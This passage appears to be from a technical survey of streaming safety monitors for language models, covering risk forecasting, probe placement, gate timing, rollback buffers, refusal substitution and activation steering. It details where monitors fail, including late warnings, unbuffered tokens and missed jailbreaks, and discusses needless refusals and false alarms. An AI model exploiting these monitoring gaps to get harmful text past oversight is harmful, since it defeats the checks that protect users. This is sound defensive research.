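This score is a correct forecast for the training data, where half of those openings did lead to harm. An inherited label is in effect a future-risk target based on one continuation, which is noisy but right on average. The score can be far too high for ordinary traffic, however, because training sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful exchanges. An opening that precedes harm half the time in training might do so once in many thousands of real conversations.

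Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid the problem by giving the highest-scoring positions most of the weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, and $\sigma$ turns the raw score $\bar{z}_t$ into a probability. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Each $\bar{z}_t$ is an average over the latest 16 tokens, which prevents one odd token from triggering an alarm.

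For example, if an exchange has three positions with raw scores of −4, −4 and 2, and $\tau = 1$, the last position receives 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 under equal weights, which would mostly penalize the low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.12 instead of 0.72, so the weighting roughly triples the penalty for a confident false alarm. The heavier penalty is appropriate because a single false alarm can block the rest of an answer.

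Both the weighting and the averaging reduced the success rate of recorded attacks, and the combination worked best. But the loss does not reward early warnings, so a monitor can achieve a low loss on a harmful exchange even if it becomes confident only near the end.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the single label differently, treating the first ten tokens of every answer as benign and giving the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, the loss penalizes scores that fluctuate or fall. This also avoids token-by-token annotation, but it mislabels the first tokens of an answer that is harmful from its opening words.

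### StreamGuard: training on sampled futures

Kavumba and colleagues trained their monitor, StreamGuard, on sampled continuations. For each partial answer, they drew four continuations from each of four models (two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters). A judge model, Qwen3Guard-8B-strict, scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score was the training target. For complete answers, they used the dataset's own label.

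The main version is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a linear classifier that gives a score at every token. Training minimises the cross-entropy between each score and its target, so the loss for a target of 0.25 is lowest when the score is also 0.25. In tests, the system flagged an answer after two consecutive tokens scored above 0.5.

Sampling needs no human annotation, but it takes a lot of computation. Labelling every position of a 200-token answer with 16 continuations each would require 3,200 continuations. But neighbouring prefixes have similar risks, and when Kavumba and colleagues labelled only about one token in eight, the monitor's overall accuracy was unchanged.

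StreamGuard averaged an F1 score of 81.9 across six collections of answers, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Two versions of Qwen3Guard that judge complete answers scored 83.6, so StreamGuard lost less than two points by judging partial text.

In a separate test of timing on 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "On time" meant no later than the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe, so a user could still have seen most of that sentence. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test contains few answers that turn harmful late. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe answers to XSTest prompts, compared with 4.6% for its rival.

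Kavumba and colleagues also varied how they built the targets. The table gives percentages for on-time warnings, misses and false alarms, along with the average F1 score.

| Training targets | On time | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four models (main version) | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 81.9 |
| Highest score among the continuations | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 79.0 |
| Lowest score among the continuations | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 80.9 |
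| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 80.9 |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict (boundary labels) | 89.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 80.4 |

Taking the highest score treats a prefix as dangerous if any sampled continuation is. This gives earlier warnings but more false alarms, and taking the lowest score has the opposite effect.

The results support forecasting as a practical alternative to boundary labels, but they don't prove it is better. StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream differ in their underlying models and training data as well as their targets. When the continuations come only from Qwen2.5 7B, StreamGuard's advantage in F1 disappears. A 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard also only matched a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, at 81.0, and raised more false alarms (6.0% against 4.9%).

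### Whether a score of 0.25 means one in four

F1 measures decisions at one threshold. It doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, which matters when choosing a threshold by weighing the harm of an unsafe answer against the drawbacks of an interruption. If a monitor is calibrated, about a quarter of the continuations from prefixes with a score of 0.25 turn out unsafe.

Huang and colleagues designed ProbGuard to give calibrated scores. They sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens for each prefix, at a temperature of 1, and trained an 8-billion-parameter monitor to predict the unsafe share. They then compared its predictions $\hat{C}_i$ with the sampled shares $\tilde{C}_i$ for $N$ new prefixes, using two measures:

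$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\tilde{C}_i - \hat{C}_i)^2, \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{mean}_b(\tilde{C}) - \text{mean}_b(\hat{C})\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared error on individual prefixes. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into ten equal ranges $B_b$ and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each. Lower is better for both. Suppose two prefixes have risks of 0 and 0.5, and a monitor gives both a score of 0.25. Its ECE is zero because the predictions are right on average. But the monitor doesn't distinguish the two prefixes, so each prediction is off by 0.25 and its Brier score is 0.0625.

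Huang and colleagues tested ten-token prefixes from three models on three datasets. ProbGuard's average Brier score was 0.029, which is 79.6% lower than the 0.142 of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 alternatives. Its average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.131, a reduction of 71.9%. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest ECE in eight.

The comparison favours ProbGuard, since most of the alternatives were designed to classify text, not to predict how often a prefix leads to harm. The experiment still shows that developers can train a monitor to give usable probabilities after the first few words of an answer. It did not test whether the probabilities stay accurate later in an answer, because the longest prefixes had 20 tokens. Huang and colleagues also trained only on harmful prompts, so an operator would need to recheck calibration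 on ordinary traffic.

### The judge and the model that continues the text

A monitor trained on sampled continuations learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. ProbGuard's judge correctly flagged 94.4% of the unsafe answers in a labelled test set and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If those rates held for every prefix, a true risk of $v$ would produce an average target of

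$$0.944\,v + 0.058\,(1 - v)$$

A completely safe prefix would get a target of about 0.06, and a prefix with a true risk of 0.25 would get 0.28. Sampling more continuations wouldn't remove this error. It also wouldn't show up in ProbGuard's Brier score, because the same judge provides the outcomes for that test.

Judges can also disagree about what counts as unsafe. On the same test set, GPT-5 flagged 41% of the answers that the dataset's annotators had labelled safe. Even a monitor that learned GPT-5's verdicts perfectly would therefore be much more cautious than one trained on the annotators' labels.

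Future risk also depends on which model continues the text. After the same dangerous opening, one model may usually refuse while another carries on, so the correct forecast differs between them. This probably explains part of the gap between StreamGuard's versions trained on Llama and Qwen continuations. For a gated system, the most relevant continuations come from the base model at the temperature used in practice, because the gate has to estimate what will happen without the intervention. Training on continuations from several models makes the monitor easier to reuse, but its scores then reflect the average risk across those models.

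Tests with Kelp suggest that the mismatch is often small between related models. Li and colleagues trained monitors on one model's answers and tested them on another's. On answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a monitor trained on the 14-billion-parameter version's answers worked almost as well as one trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's own. A monitor trained on a Llama model's answers worked noticeably worse, particularly when a single flagged token was enough to stop an answer.

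### Text, output probabilities or hidden states

A monitor that reads only text can work with any model, including one available only through an online service. StreamGuard's training targets also work for monitors that split text into tokens differently. The main drawback is that a separate language model must process the answer. *SentGuard* (2026) reduces this computation by running its monitor only at the end of each sentence, so a 200-token answer with ten sentences needs ten checks instead of 200. The monitor also evaluates complete sentences, but an unsafe sentence can finish before it is checked.

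ProbGuard reads the base model's next-token probabilities, which include words that were likely but not selected. At each step, it takes the lists of numbers that represent the 50 most probable tokens inside the monitor and averages them, weighted by probability. This average is the monitor's input, and it has the same format for every base model. If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.45 and "Sure" 0.55, the input reflects both words even though only one appears in the answer.

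Including the probabilities helped only modestly. For a Qwen model, a version that Huang and colleagues trained on the chosen tokens alone had a Brier score of 0.0159 on one dataset, compared with 0.0141 for the full ProbGuard and 0.1151 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of ProbGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard-Stream there must therefore come from its training targets. The probabilities helped more with a Llama model, lowering the score from 0.0286 to 0.0227.

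Hidden states contain at least as much information as the probabilities computed from them. Reading them takes little extra compute, since the base model has already calculated them. But their format differs between models, so a probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another. A probe that Huang and colleagues trained on a Qwen model's hidden states had a Brier score of 0.0886, much worse than the versions that read text or probabilities. Since the hidden states contain the information, the probe probably extracted it poorly.

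### Which hidden state to read

SafeRI reads the final-layer state of the latest token, but evidence from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, suggests that this state is a poor indicator of harm. They collected hidden states every 25 tokens from harmful and benign conversations and found it hard to tell the two apart from the states of the latest tokens. The difference became much clearer when they inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the state there.

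The system pauses at regular intervals and creates a temporary branch of the text. It adds the opening tokens to the branch, reads the hidden state at one of them, and then discards the branch, so the user never sees the insertion. Because the model reuses its stored results for the earlier text, a check takes about as much computation as generating one more token. A linear probe on these states achieved more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data across several model families.

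Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to safety training, which teaches models to refuse immediately after the opening tokens. The hidden states at those tokens therefore come to reflect whether the preceding text is harmful. Inserting the tokens again partway through an answer triggers the same assessment, which now takes the partial answer into account. This training is shallow and leaves the rest of an answer poorly protected, but it also makes the reinserted tokens a useful place to check the answer. The word "assistant" within the opening tokens often gave the clearest signal, while an inserted line break worked much less well.

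Another version uses no probe. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens on the branch and, if the model refuses, ends the answer with that refusal. This needs no training, but it depends on how readily the model refuses. Given 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the probe detected at least 99.7% of harmful answers. The probe also raised fewer false alarms on XSTest (0.4% compared with 6.2%).

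SafeRI's monitor may still work despite these results. Its F1 of 0.902 and the 99.5% accuracy come from different models and tests, so they aren't comparable. The training labels also differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled states at fixed intervals, so many states from harmful conversations would belong to ordinary words such as "the". Ma and colleagues gave a positive label only to the state just before the danger, where the latest token is more likely to carry a signal.

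Other experiments suggest that the latest states are useful, but that results depend on how the classifier is trained and how it combines information over time. In Kelp's experiments, a small classifier reading only the latest token's state achieved an F1 of 0.50 on one dataset when any flagged token could stop the answer. Adding a running memory of earlier states raised this only to 0.51, and changing the training loss alone lowered it to 0.41, but the two together reached 0.83. Cunningham and colleagues also read the states of ordinary tokens, but they combine states from every layer and average the scores over time. Their probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier built from a small Claude model.

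The choice also affects how quickly a gate can respond. SafeRI computes a new score at every token without an extra pass through the model. Zhang and colleagues checked every 25 tokens in their attack tests, so an answer could turn harmful just after one check and continue for 24 tokens before the next. More frequent checks would shorten that gap, but each check requires an extra pass through the model.

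## When a warning takes effect: the next token, earlier tokens or the whole answer

Until the system acts on a risk score, the model may keep writing harmful text and the user may read it. How much of it reaches the user depends on how often the monitor runs, which tokens the system can still change and how long the software waits before showing text.

### What the monitor reads and what the system can change

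Causal monitoring reads only the prefix and changes only tokens the model has not yet generated. Retroactive monitoring withdraws, replaces or blocks text the model has already generated. Each term covers both what the monitor may read and which tokens the system may change, which are separate design choices.

SafeRI scores the prefix for risk and changes only later tokens, so Ma and colleagues call its intervention "causal but not retroactive". A conventional guard model reads the finished answer and can only pass, block or replace it. Rollback systems also read only the prefix, but when the risk is too high they delete the latest tokens and have the model write that part again.

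Deleting a token protects the user only if the user has not seen it. Many services stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model writes it. For a rollback to go unnoticed, the software has to hold back the newest tokens.

### SafeRI's gate, step by step

At step $t$, the model runs a forward pass, which means it computes all its layers once, on the text up to token $t-1$. The gate $g_t$ determines whether the adapter takes part. This pass produces the probabilities for token $t$ and also the hidden state from which the monitor calculates the risk score $r_t$. By the time the score exists, the probabilities for token $t$ are fixed, and the software draws the token from them whatever the score. The score can change only the next step, through a counter $c$:

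$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} K & \text{if } r_t > \tau \\ \max(c_t - 1,\, 0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad g_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_{t+1} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold. A warning starts a counter that keeps the gate open for $K$ steps, and each new warning resets the counter to $K$. Without the counter, the gate could close as soon as the first cautious words lowered the score, before the answer had fully shifted to a safe one.

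The table shows invented scores for 12 tokens from the middle of an imaginary answer. The threshold is 0.8 and $K$ is 8, as in Ma and colleagues' main experiments.

| Token | Counter | Who writes the token | Risk score | Next counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Base model | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Base model | 0.88 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | Model with adapter | 0.91 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | Model with adapter | 0.42 | 7 |
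| 5 | 7 | Model with adapter | 0.20 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | Model with adapter | 0.11 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | Model with adapter | 0.08 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | Model with adapter | 0.06 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | Model with adapter | 0.05 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | Model with adapter | 0.05 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | Model with adapter | 0.04 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | Base model | 0.04 | 0 |

The score first exceeds the threshold at token 2, too late to change that token, so the adapter starts with token 3. Another warning at token 3 resets the counter and keeps the gate open one token longer than the first warning alone would have. The base model writes tokens 1, 2 and 12, although token 12 continues text that the adapter has altered.

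Because of this delay, the training labels must mark a state before the harm begins. The score can change token $n$ only if it crosses the threshold at step $n-1$, when the model has read up to token $n-2$. In the table, the warning that changes token 3 is based on text that ends with token 1. If a monitor reacted only to harmful words it had already read, the base model would write two harmful tokens before the adapter started.

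Ma and colleagues label as positive the state just before the first clearly risky token. Even a warning at that state comes too late to change that token, and the adapter takes over at the next one. A single token may be only part of a word, so the risky token will often reveal little. To prevent it as well, annotators would have to mark the boundary one token earlier.

The delay is avoidable, because the score is available before the software draws the token. A system that stops the answer could act immediately. SafeRI needs new probabilities, which require another forward pass with the adapter on. It could repeat the pass whenever the gate opens, with some extra computation, but instead the adapter takes effect one token later. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor with the same timing for models that take images as well as text. One pass both judges the text so far and predicts the next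 token. Operators can use the monitor's verdicts to report, interrupt or steer an answer, and only steering has to wait for new probabilities.

Everything the base model wrote before the adapter started stays in the answer. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a user sends a picture of a nuclear explosion and asks how to manufacture nuclear weapons. The answer keeps its opening description of the picture and then turns into a refusal. SafeRI holds back no text, so users wait only for the extra computation. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the base model, even though SafeRI's answers were shorter.

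### Scoring tokens before accepting one

A system can avoid intervening a token too late by scoring several candidates before it accepts one. In Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding, the model proposes likely next tokens, the monitor scores the text with each candidate attached, and the software rejects those that carry too much risk. The monitor therefore scores every token before the user sees it.

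Scoring candidate words helps most at words that change an answer's direction. In the earlier example, "However" usually led to harm and other words rarely did, but a single score for the existing text could not separate the two cases. If the monitor scores each candidate, the system can reject "However" and still allow the other words.

Scoring ten candidates at each step raises the number of scores for a 200-token answer from 200 to 2,000. Each candidate also adds only one token to the prefix, so the monitor can still miss a danger that emerges over a whole paragraph.

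### Checking at intervals

Checking every token takes an especially large amount of compute if a separate guard model has to reread the text from the beginning each time. For a 400-token answer, the guard would read 80,200 tokens in total. Checking every 25 tokens reduces this to 3,400, and every 100 tokens to 1,000.

Longer intervals give the guard more new text to judge at each check, but they let more harmful text through. If the software streams the answer and harm is equally likely to begin at any token, the user sees an average of 13 harmful tokens by the next check at the shorter interval and 50.5 at the longer one.

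Some monitors store their earlier results, so they can check every token without rereading the text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows that Qwen3Guard-Stream's processing time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while a guard that rereads the text takes longer, and the difference increases as the answer grows. Some versions of PGuard can report a score only every few tokens but still update their record of the text at every token, so each score reflects everything written so far.

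A monitor that checks text frequently can still flag unsafe content late. In about 86% of cases in the Qwen team's tests, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. When the text included the model's reasoning, which is less orderly than a final answer, the monitor detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

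A separate monitor also needs time to reach a verdict, and the model may keep writing while it does. Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many extra tokens the user sees as

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \max\left(0,\ \left\lceil \frac{d}{m} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

where $d$ is the time the monitor takes to decide, $m$ is the average time the model takes to write a token, and the brackets mean rounding up. Their 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and a Llama 3 model of the same size took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so the formula gives no extra tokens. A monitor that took 35 milliseconds would let three more through. The same slow monitor would let none through with a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 99 milliseconds per token. The formula uses averages, so with the two 8-billion-parameter models a slightly slow decision could still let a token through.

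### Holding text back until a check

If the software shows text only after a check, users never see the harmful text that the monitor catches in time. *SentGuard* describes a buffer that holds each sentence until a guard has approved it. The model generates the next sentence while the guard checks the current one.

This overlap removes most of the delay. In a simulation, an average answer had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. At speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only the 36 milliseconds of the final check. At 320 tokens per second, the model finished each piece before the guard had checked the previous one, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

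These figures measure how much later the answer finishes and exclude the wait for the first piece. At 20 tokens per second, a user waits half a second for ten tokens before the first check begins. This delay lets the guard stop an unsafe sentence before anyone reads it. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe test answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. When it misses the first unsafe sentence and catches the second, the first has already been shown to the user.

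Commercial services offer the same choice between delaying text to check it and showing it unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes for the guardrails that Amazon provides with its hosted models. The default mode checks each piece of an answer before sending it, while the other sends text immediately and checks it in the background. AWS warns that in the second mode users may see inappropriate content before the check finishes, and that the system can block only the pieces that follow. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information.

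### Rolling back hidden text

A buffer also lets the system repair an answer instead of ending it. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the newest 40 tokens hidden and has a guard model check the whole text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the software deletes the hidden tokens and returns the model's internal state to the point before them. The model then writes 40 new tokens with an intervention switched on, and the guard checks again. In the main tests, the system could make up to five attempts.

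Each token stays hidden for 40 steps, so the guard checks it twice before the user sees it. If a danger becomes clear only after that, the user has already seen the start of the dangerous text, and the rollback removes only the part that is still hidden.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with questions from BeaverTails, a collection of safety tests. Without any intervention, 12.3% of the answers were harmful. Rolling back and sampling again reduced this only to 10.1%, since sampling again from the same point often leads to the same kind of answer. When the model first had to criticise what it had written, the figure fell to 4.5%, so most of the improvement came from this step.

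With self-criticism, users waited an average of 57 tokens per answer. Every answer has an initial wait of 40 tokens, so the other 17 correspond to about 0.43 rewrites per answer. At 50 tokens per second, the total wait would be just over a second.

Hu and colleagues also compared allowing more attempts with enlarging the buffer, both of which make users wait longer. With a 20-token buffer, more attempts stopped helping once the share of harmful answers had fallen to about 4.5%. Enlarging the buffer reduced the share to about 1% when users waited for around 120 tokens per answer. Answer quality gradually declined in both cases. The larger buffer may have helped because a short rollback can leave the model in the middle of a harmful answer, so that every new attempt continues from harmful text. But a larger buffer also gives the guard more text to check before release and the intervention more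 tokens to change, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered most.

One version of the system reduces computation by rolling back once, then leaving the intervention on for the rest of the answer without further checks. This is like a SafeRI gate that never closes after its first warning. Hu and colleagues tested it with contrastive decoding, which makes tokens less likely if an unsafe model would favour them. At the strongest setting, the average wait fell from 58 to 40 tokens and harmful answers from 4.6% to 3.5%, but the answers' win rate against GPT-4o's fell from 49.6% to 45.4%. At the next weaker setting, harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 9.6%. Dropping the later checks was therefore safe only when the intervention was strong, and leaving a strong intervention on lowered the quality of the text that followed.

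CARE always rolls back by the length of its buffer, which may not be far enough to reach the point where the answer went wrong. *RBCBF* treats a violation as the result of risk built up along the prefix, and chooses the rollback point from the steps that contributed most to it. It then adjusts the next-token probabilities to satisfy several safety rules at once. In jailbreak tests, it produced fewer harmful answers than earlier rollback methods and repeated violations much less often.

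Longer rollbacks are harder to hide from the user. The software must either hold back as much text as the longest rollback could delete, or remove words that the user has already seen. In the extreme case, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to produce a reset token that discards the whole answer so far. Their system removes the discarded text only when generation is complete, so a service using it would have to hold back the whole answer to hide every false start.

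### Judging the finished answer

A conventional guard model has the most evidence because it reads the complete answer. According to *FreoStream*, monitors of unfinished text tend to flag sensitive but harmless content and miss some jailbreaks because they lack the later tokens. With a conventional guard, however, the service must either make users wait for the complete answer or show them text before the guard has judged it. If the service streams the answer first, the guard can only withdraw text that the user has probably read.

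*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the finished answer to correct needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The system checks whether the model's reply is a refusal and compares this with a risk score for the request. If the model answered a high-risk request, the system substitutes a fixed refusal. If it refused a low-risk request, the system prompts the model to try again with extra guidance. Otherwise the first reply stands. SafeRI cannot correct needless refusals because its gate opens only when it predicts danger.

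RISA waits for the complete reply, which makes more evidence available than acting earlier would, but it checks only whether the model refused. The risk score comes from fixed rules about the wording of the request or, when no rule applies, from a probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. If a request scored high enough, RISA would therefore replace even a careful and harmless overview with a refusal.

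Chang and colleagues tested RISA on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. On three sets of harmful prompts, correct refusals rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. One model's needless refusals fell from 55% to 46% on a test called OR-Bench. But on the harmless XSTest prompts, needless refusals rose by 3 to 10 points for all three models, because RISA replaced some good answers with refusals.

A fixed refusal always succeeds once the system selects it, but an attempt to reverse a needless refusal can fail. The system must first try again, with probability $q$, and the model must then give an answer, with probability $\rho$, so the chance of success is $q\rho$. For example, if $q$ is 0.7 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the system corrects only 35% of needless refusals. On XSTest, RISA tried again for at most 30% of needless refusals on any model, although there were few such cases. Each new attempt also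 adds the time needed to write another reply.

### Text and actions that nobody can take back

A design's timing matters most when someone reads the answer as the model writes it. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer at 50 tokens per second, and the harm begins at token 101. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose also that each monitor runs instantly and flags a text at the first harmful token it processes.

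| Design | Harmful tokens the user sees | Wait for the first word | Tokens read before the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at every token, as in SafeRI | 2 | 0.02 s | 101 |
| Scoring candidates first | 0 | 0.02 s | 101 |
| Check every 25 tokens, no buffer | 25 | 0.02 s | 125 |
| Check every 100 tokens, no buffer | 100 | 0.02 s | 200 |
| 40-token buffer with rollback, as in CARE | 0 | 0.8 s | 120 |
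| Finished answer, held back | 0 | 4 s | 200 |
| Finished answer, streamed | 100 | 0.02 s | 200 |

The example is a worst case for checks at intervals, because the harm begins just after one. It also favours designs that act early, because it leaves out the extra mistakes that real monitors make when they have less text. A forecaster could reduce SafeRI's two tokens to none by warning in time. With the rollback design, the user would also see the text pause for another 0.8 seconds while the model rewrote the deleted part.

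By the time a system removes text from the screen, the user may already have read or copied it, and a program that receives the stream may have stored it or passed it on.

Intervening late can do more damage when the model is an agent, which acts by writing commands (tool calls) that software executes. Once the software has deleted a file or sent a message, blocking the rest of the answer does not undo that. But a tool call has no effect until it is executed, and usually nobody needs to read it as the model writes. A guard can therefore check the complete command before execution, and the only delay is the time the check takes.

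*StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works on an agent's individual steps. A model creates training data for the guard by rewriting a risky step in two ways while keeping the earlier steps fixed. In one version, the agent declines to execute the step. In the other, it explains the risk and continues the task by either removing the harmful part of the command or proposing a safer tool call.

Rollback also works inside a step, before the software executes anything. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) describes a controller that deletes the latest tokens of an agent's output and cuts back the model's stored results to match, so the model does not process the earlier text again. Most successful recoveries needed only one rollback. But the errors were structural, so this does not show how well a single rollback would correct a harmful plan.

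Once an agent has acted, undoing the action takes another action. *SafeLoop* (2026) applies rollback to robots, where a separate controller has to move the machine back while time keeps passing. The system therefore predicts hazards a short time ahead and tries to act before they become irreversible. An agent may have no way to undo a sent message, so the check has to come before it sends one.

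## What the system does when risk is predicted

Predicting risk helps only if the system's next action makes the rest of the answer safer. The bluntest action is to stop generating the answer. More specific actions change the text the model reads, its hidden states, its next-token probabilities or its weights. These can preserve more of a useful answer, but they need more access to the model, and whether most of them work depends on how the model responds.

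| Action | What it changes | Access the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or substitute a refusal | The text the user receives | The output text |
| Insert a hidden instruction | The text the model continues | The ability to add tokens to a partial answer |
| Add a steering vector | Hidden states in chosen layers | Read and write access to hidden states |
| Switch on extra output weights | The token scores | The final hidden state and the output weights |
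| Mix in a safety expert | The next-token probabilities | Full probabilities from two models with the same vocabulary |
| Switch on an adapter | Weights inside chosen layers | The model's weights, and software that can switch the adapter between tokens |

### Stopping the answer or substituting a refusal

The simplest system cuts the answer off or replaces it with a fixed refusal. This works with any model and always takes effect. But a false alarm deprives a legitimate user, such as an accountant asking how auditors detect embezzlement, of the whole answer.

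Even when the system correctly predicts risk, a fixed refusal may be worse than what the model would have written. *ALTSTEER* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 93.5% of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, but only 12.9% of its answers combined a refusal with an explanation or a safer alternative. For a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, that share was 96.0%. A fixed refusal would therefore discard useful explanations or alternatives from most of the Qwen model's answers, but from few of the Llama model's.

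### Inserting a hidden instruction

A system can also prompt the model to respond safely and let it continue generating. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) describes one such system, SafeNudge. A small classifier computes a risk score from the final hidden state at the latest token. When the score exceeds a threshold, the software replaces that token with a sentence, written as if by the model, that apologises for nearly giving an unsafe response and promises a very safe one. The user doesn't see this sentence.

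The model would normally start afresh after such a promise, leaving the visible text broken off mid-sentence. The software therefore copies the last few visible tokens to after the hidden instruction, so the model continues from those words. In one example, the answer had begun to describe a website promoting conspiracy theories "for the purpose of". The model went on to design that site when it had no instruction, but with the instruction it continued the sentence with "education and exposure" and designed a site that debunks the theories.

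Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on 260 harmful requests, forcing each answer to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". The share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 fell from 55.4% to 25.0%. On a version of the same model that others had modified to remove its refusals, it fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. SafeNudge's instruction probably relies on the model's existing safety training, so it has little effect where that training is missing.

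SafeNudge also increased the time per token by about a third and lowered the original model's score on an instruction-following test from 0.61 to 0.55. Fonseca and colleagues allow only one hidden instruction per answer because repeated ones slow generation. Nothing else in the system intervenes if the model does not follow that instruction.

### Steering hidden states under a condition

A model's hidden states tend to differ in a consistent direction between answers that refuse and answers that comply. Developers can estimate this direction from examples and add it to the hidden states as a steering vector, which makes a refusal more likely. But if they add it during every answer, the model also starts refusing harmless requests.

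Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a rule, known as CAST, that adds the vector only under a condition:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector, $\alpha$ is its strength and $\theta$ is the threshold. The condition vector $c$ points in the direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along $c$. The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 if $h$ lies along $c$ and 0 if the two are perpendicular. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply a further transformation to the projection, and in some layers the inequality is reversed. Once the condition holds, the software adds $v$ in every later forward pass for the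 rest of the answer.

CAST does not train any weights. Lee and colleagues derived the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each combined with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They derived the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and a matching set of harmless ones, then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions.

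The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the prompts used to build the condition vector. The gate can fail badly on other material. When ALTSTEER's developers rebuilt CAST for Llama 3.1, it treated many mathematics questions as harmful, and the model's accuracy on a test of school-level problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. This result comes from the developers of a competing method, and a threshold search that included mathematics might have prevented it. But an operator can't include every kind of harmless question in the search, and a false alarm can ruin the answer when the steering vector is strong.

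### Steering without a sharp threshold

One way to limit the damage from a mistake is to steer in proportion to the risk. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace CAST's two settings with a strength $s(h)$ between 0 and 1, calculated separately for each token:

$$h' = (1 - s(h))\,h + s(h)\,T(h)$$

where $T(h)$ is the hidden state after full steering by any existing method. A simple classifier, trained to separate unwanted text from neutral text, supplies $s$. A score of 0.1 moves the state only a tenth of the way. The drawback is that the classifier's output never reaches exactly zero, so every token changes slightly and the system no longer guarantees that an unflagged answer stays the same.

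Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, also use no explicit threshold. Their system calculates the steering vector from the hidden state itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda\, \tilde{\Delta} P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes every direction occupied by the hidden states of a sample of harmless prompts, so $Ph$ is close to zero for those prompts. The developers then fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ so that $\tilde{\Delta}Ph$ is close to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

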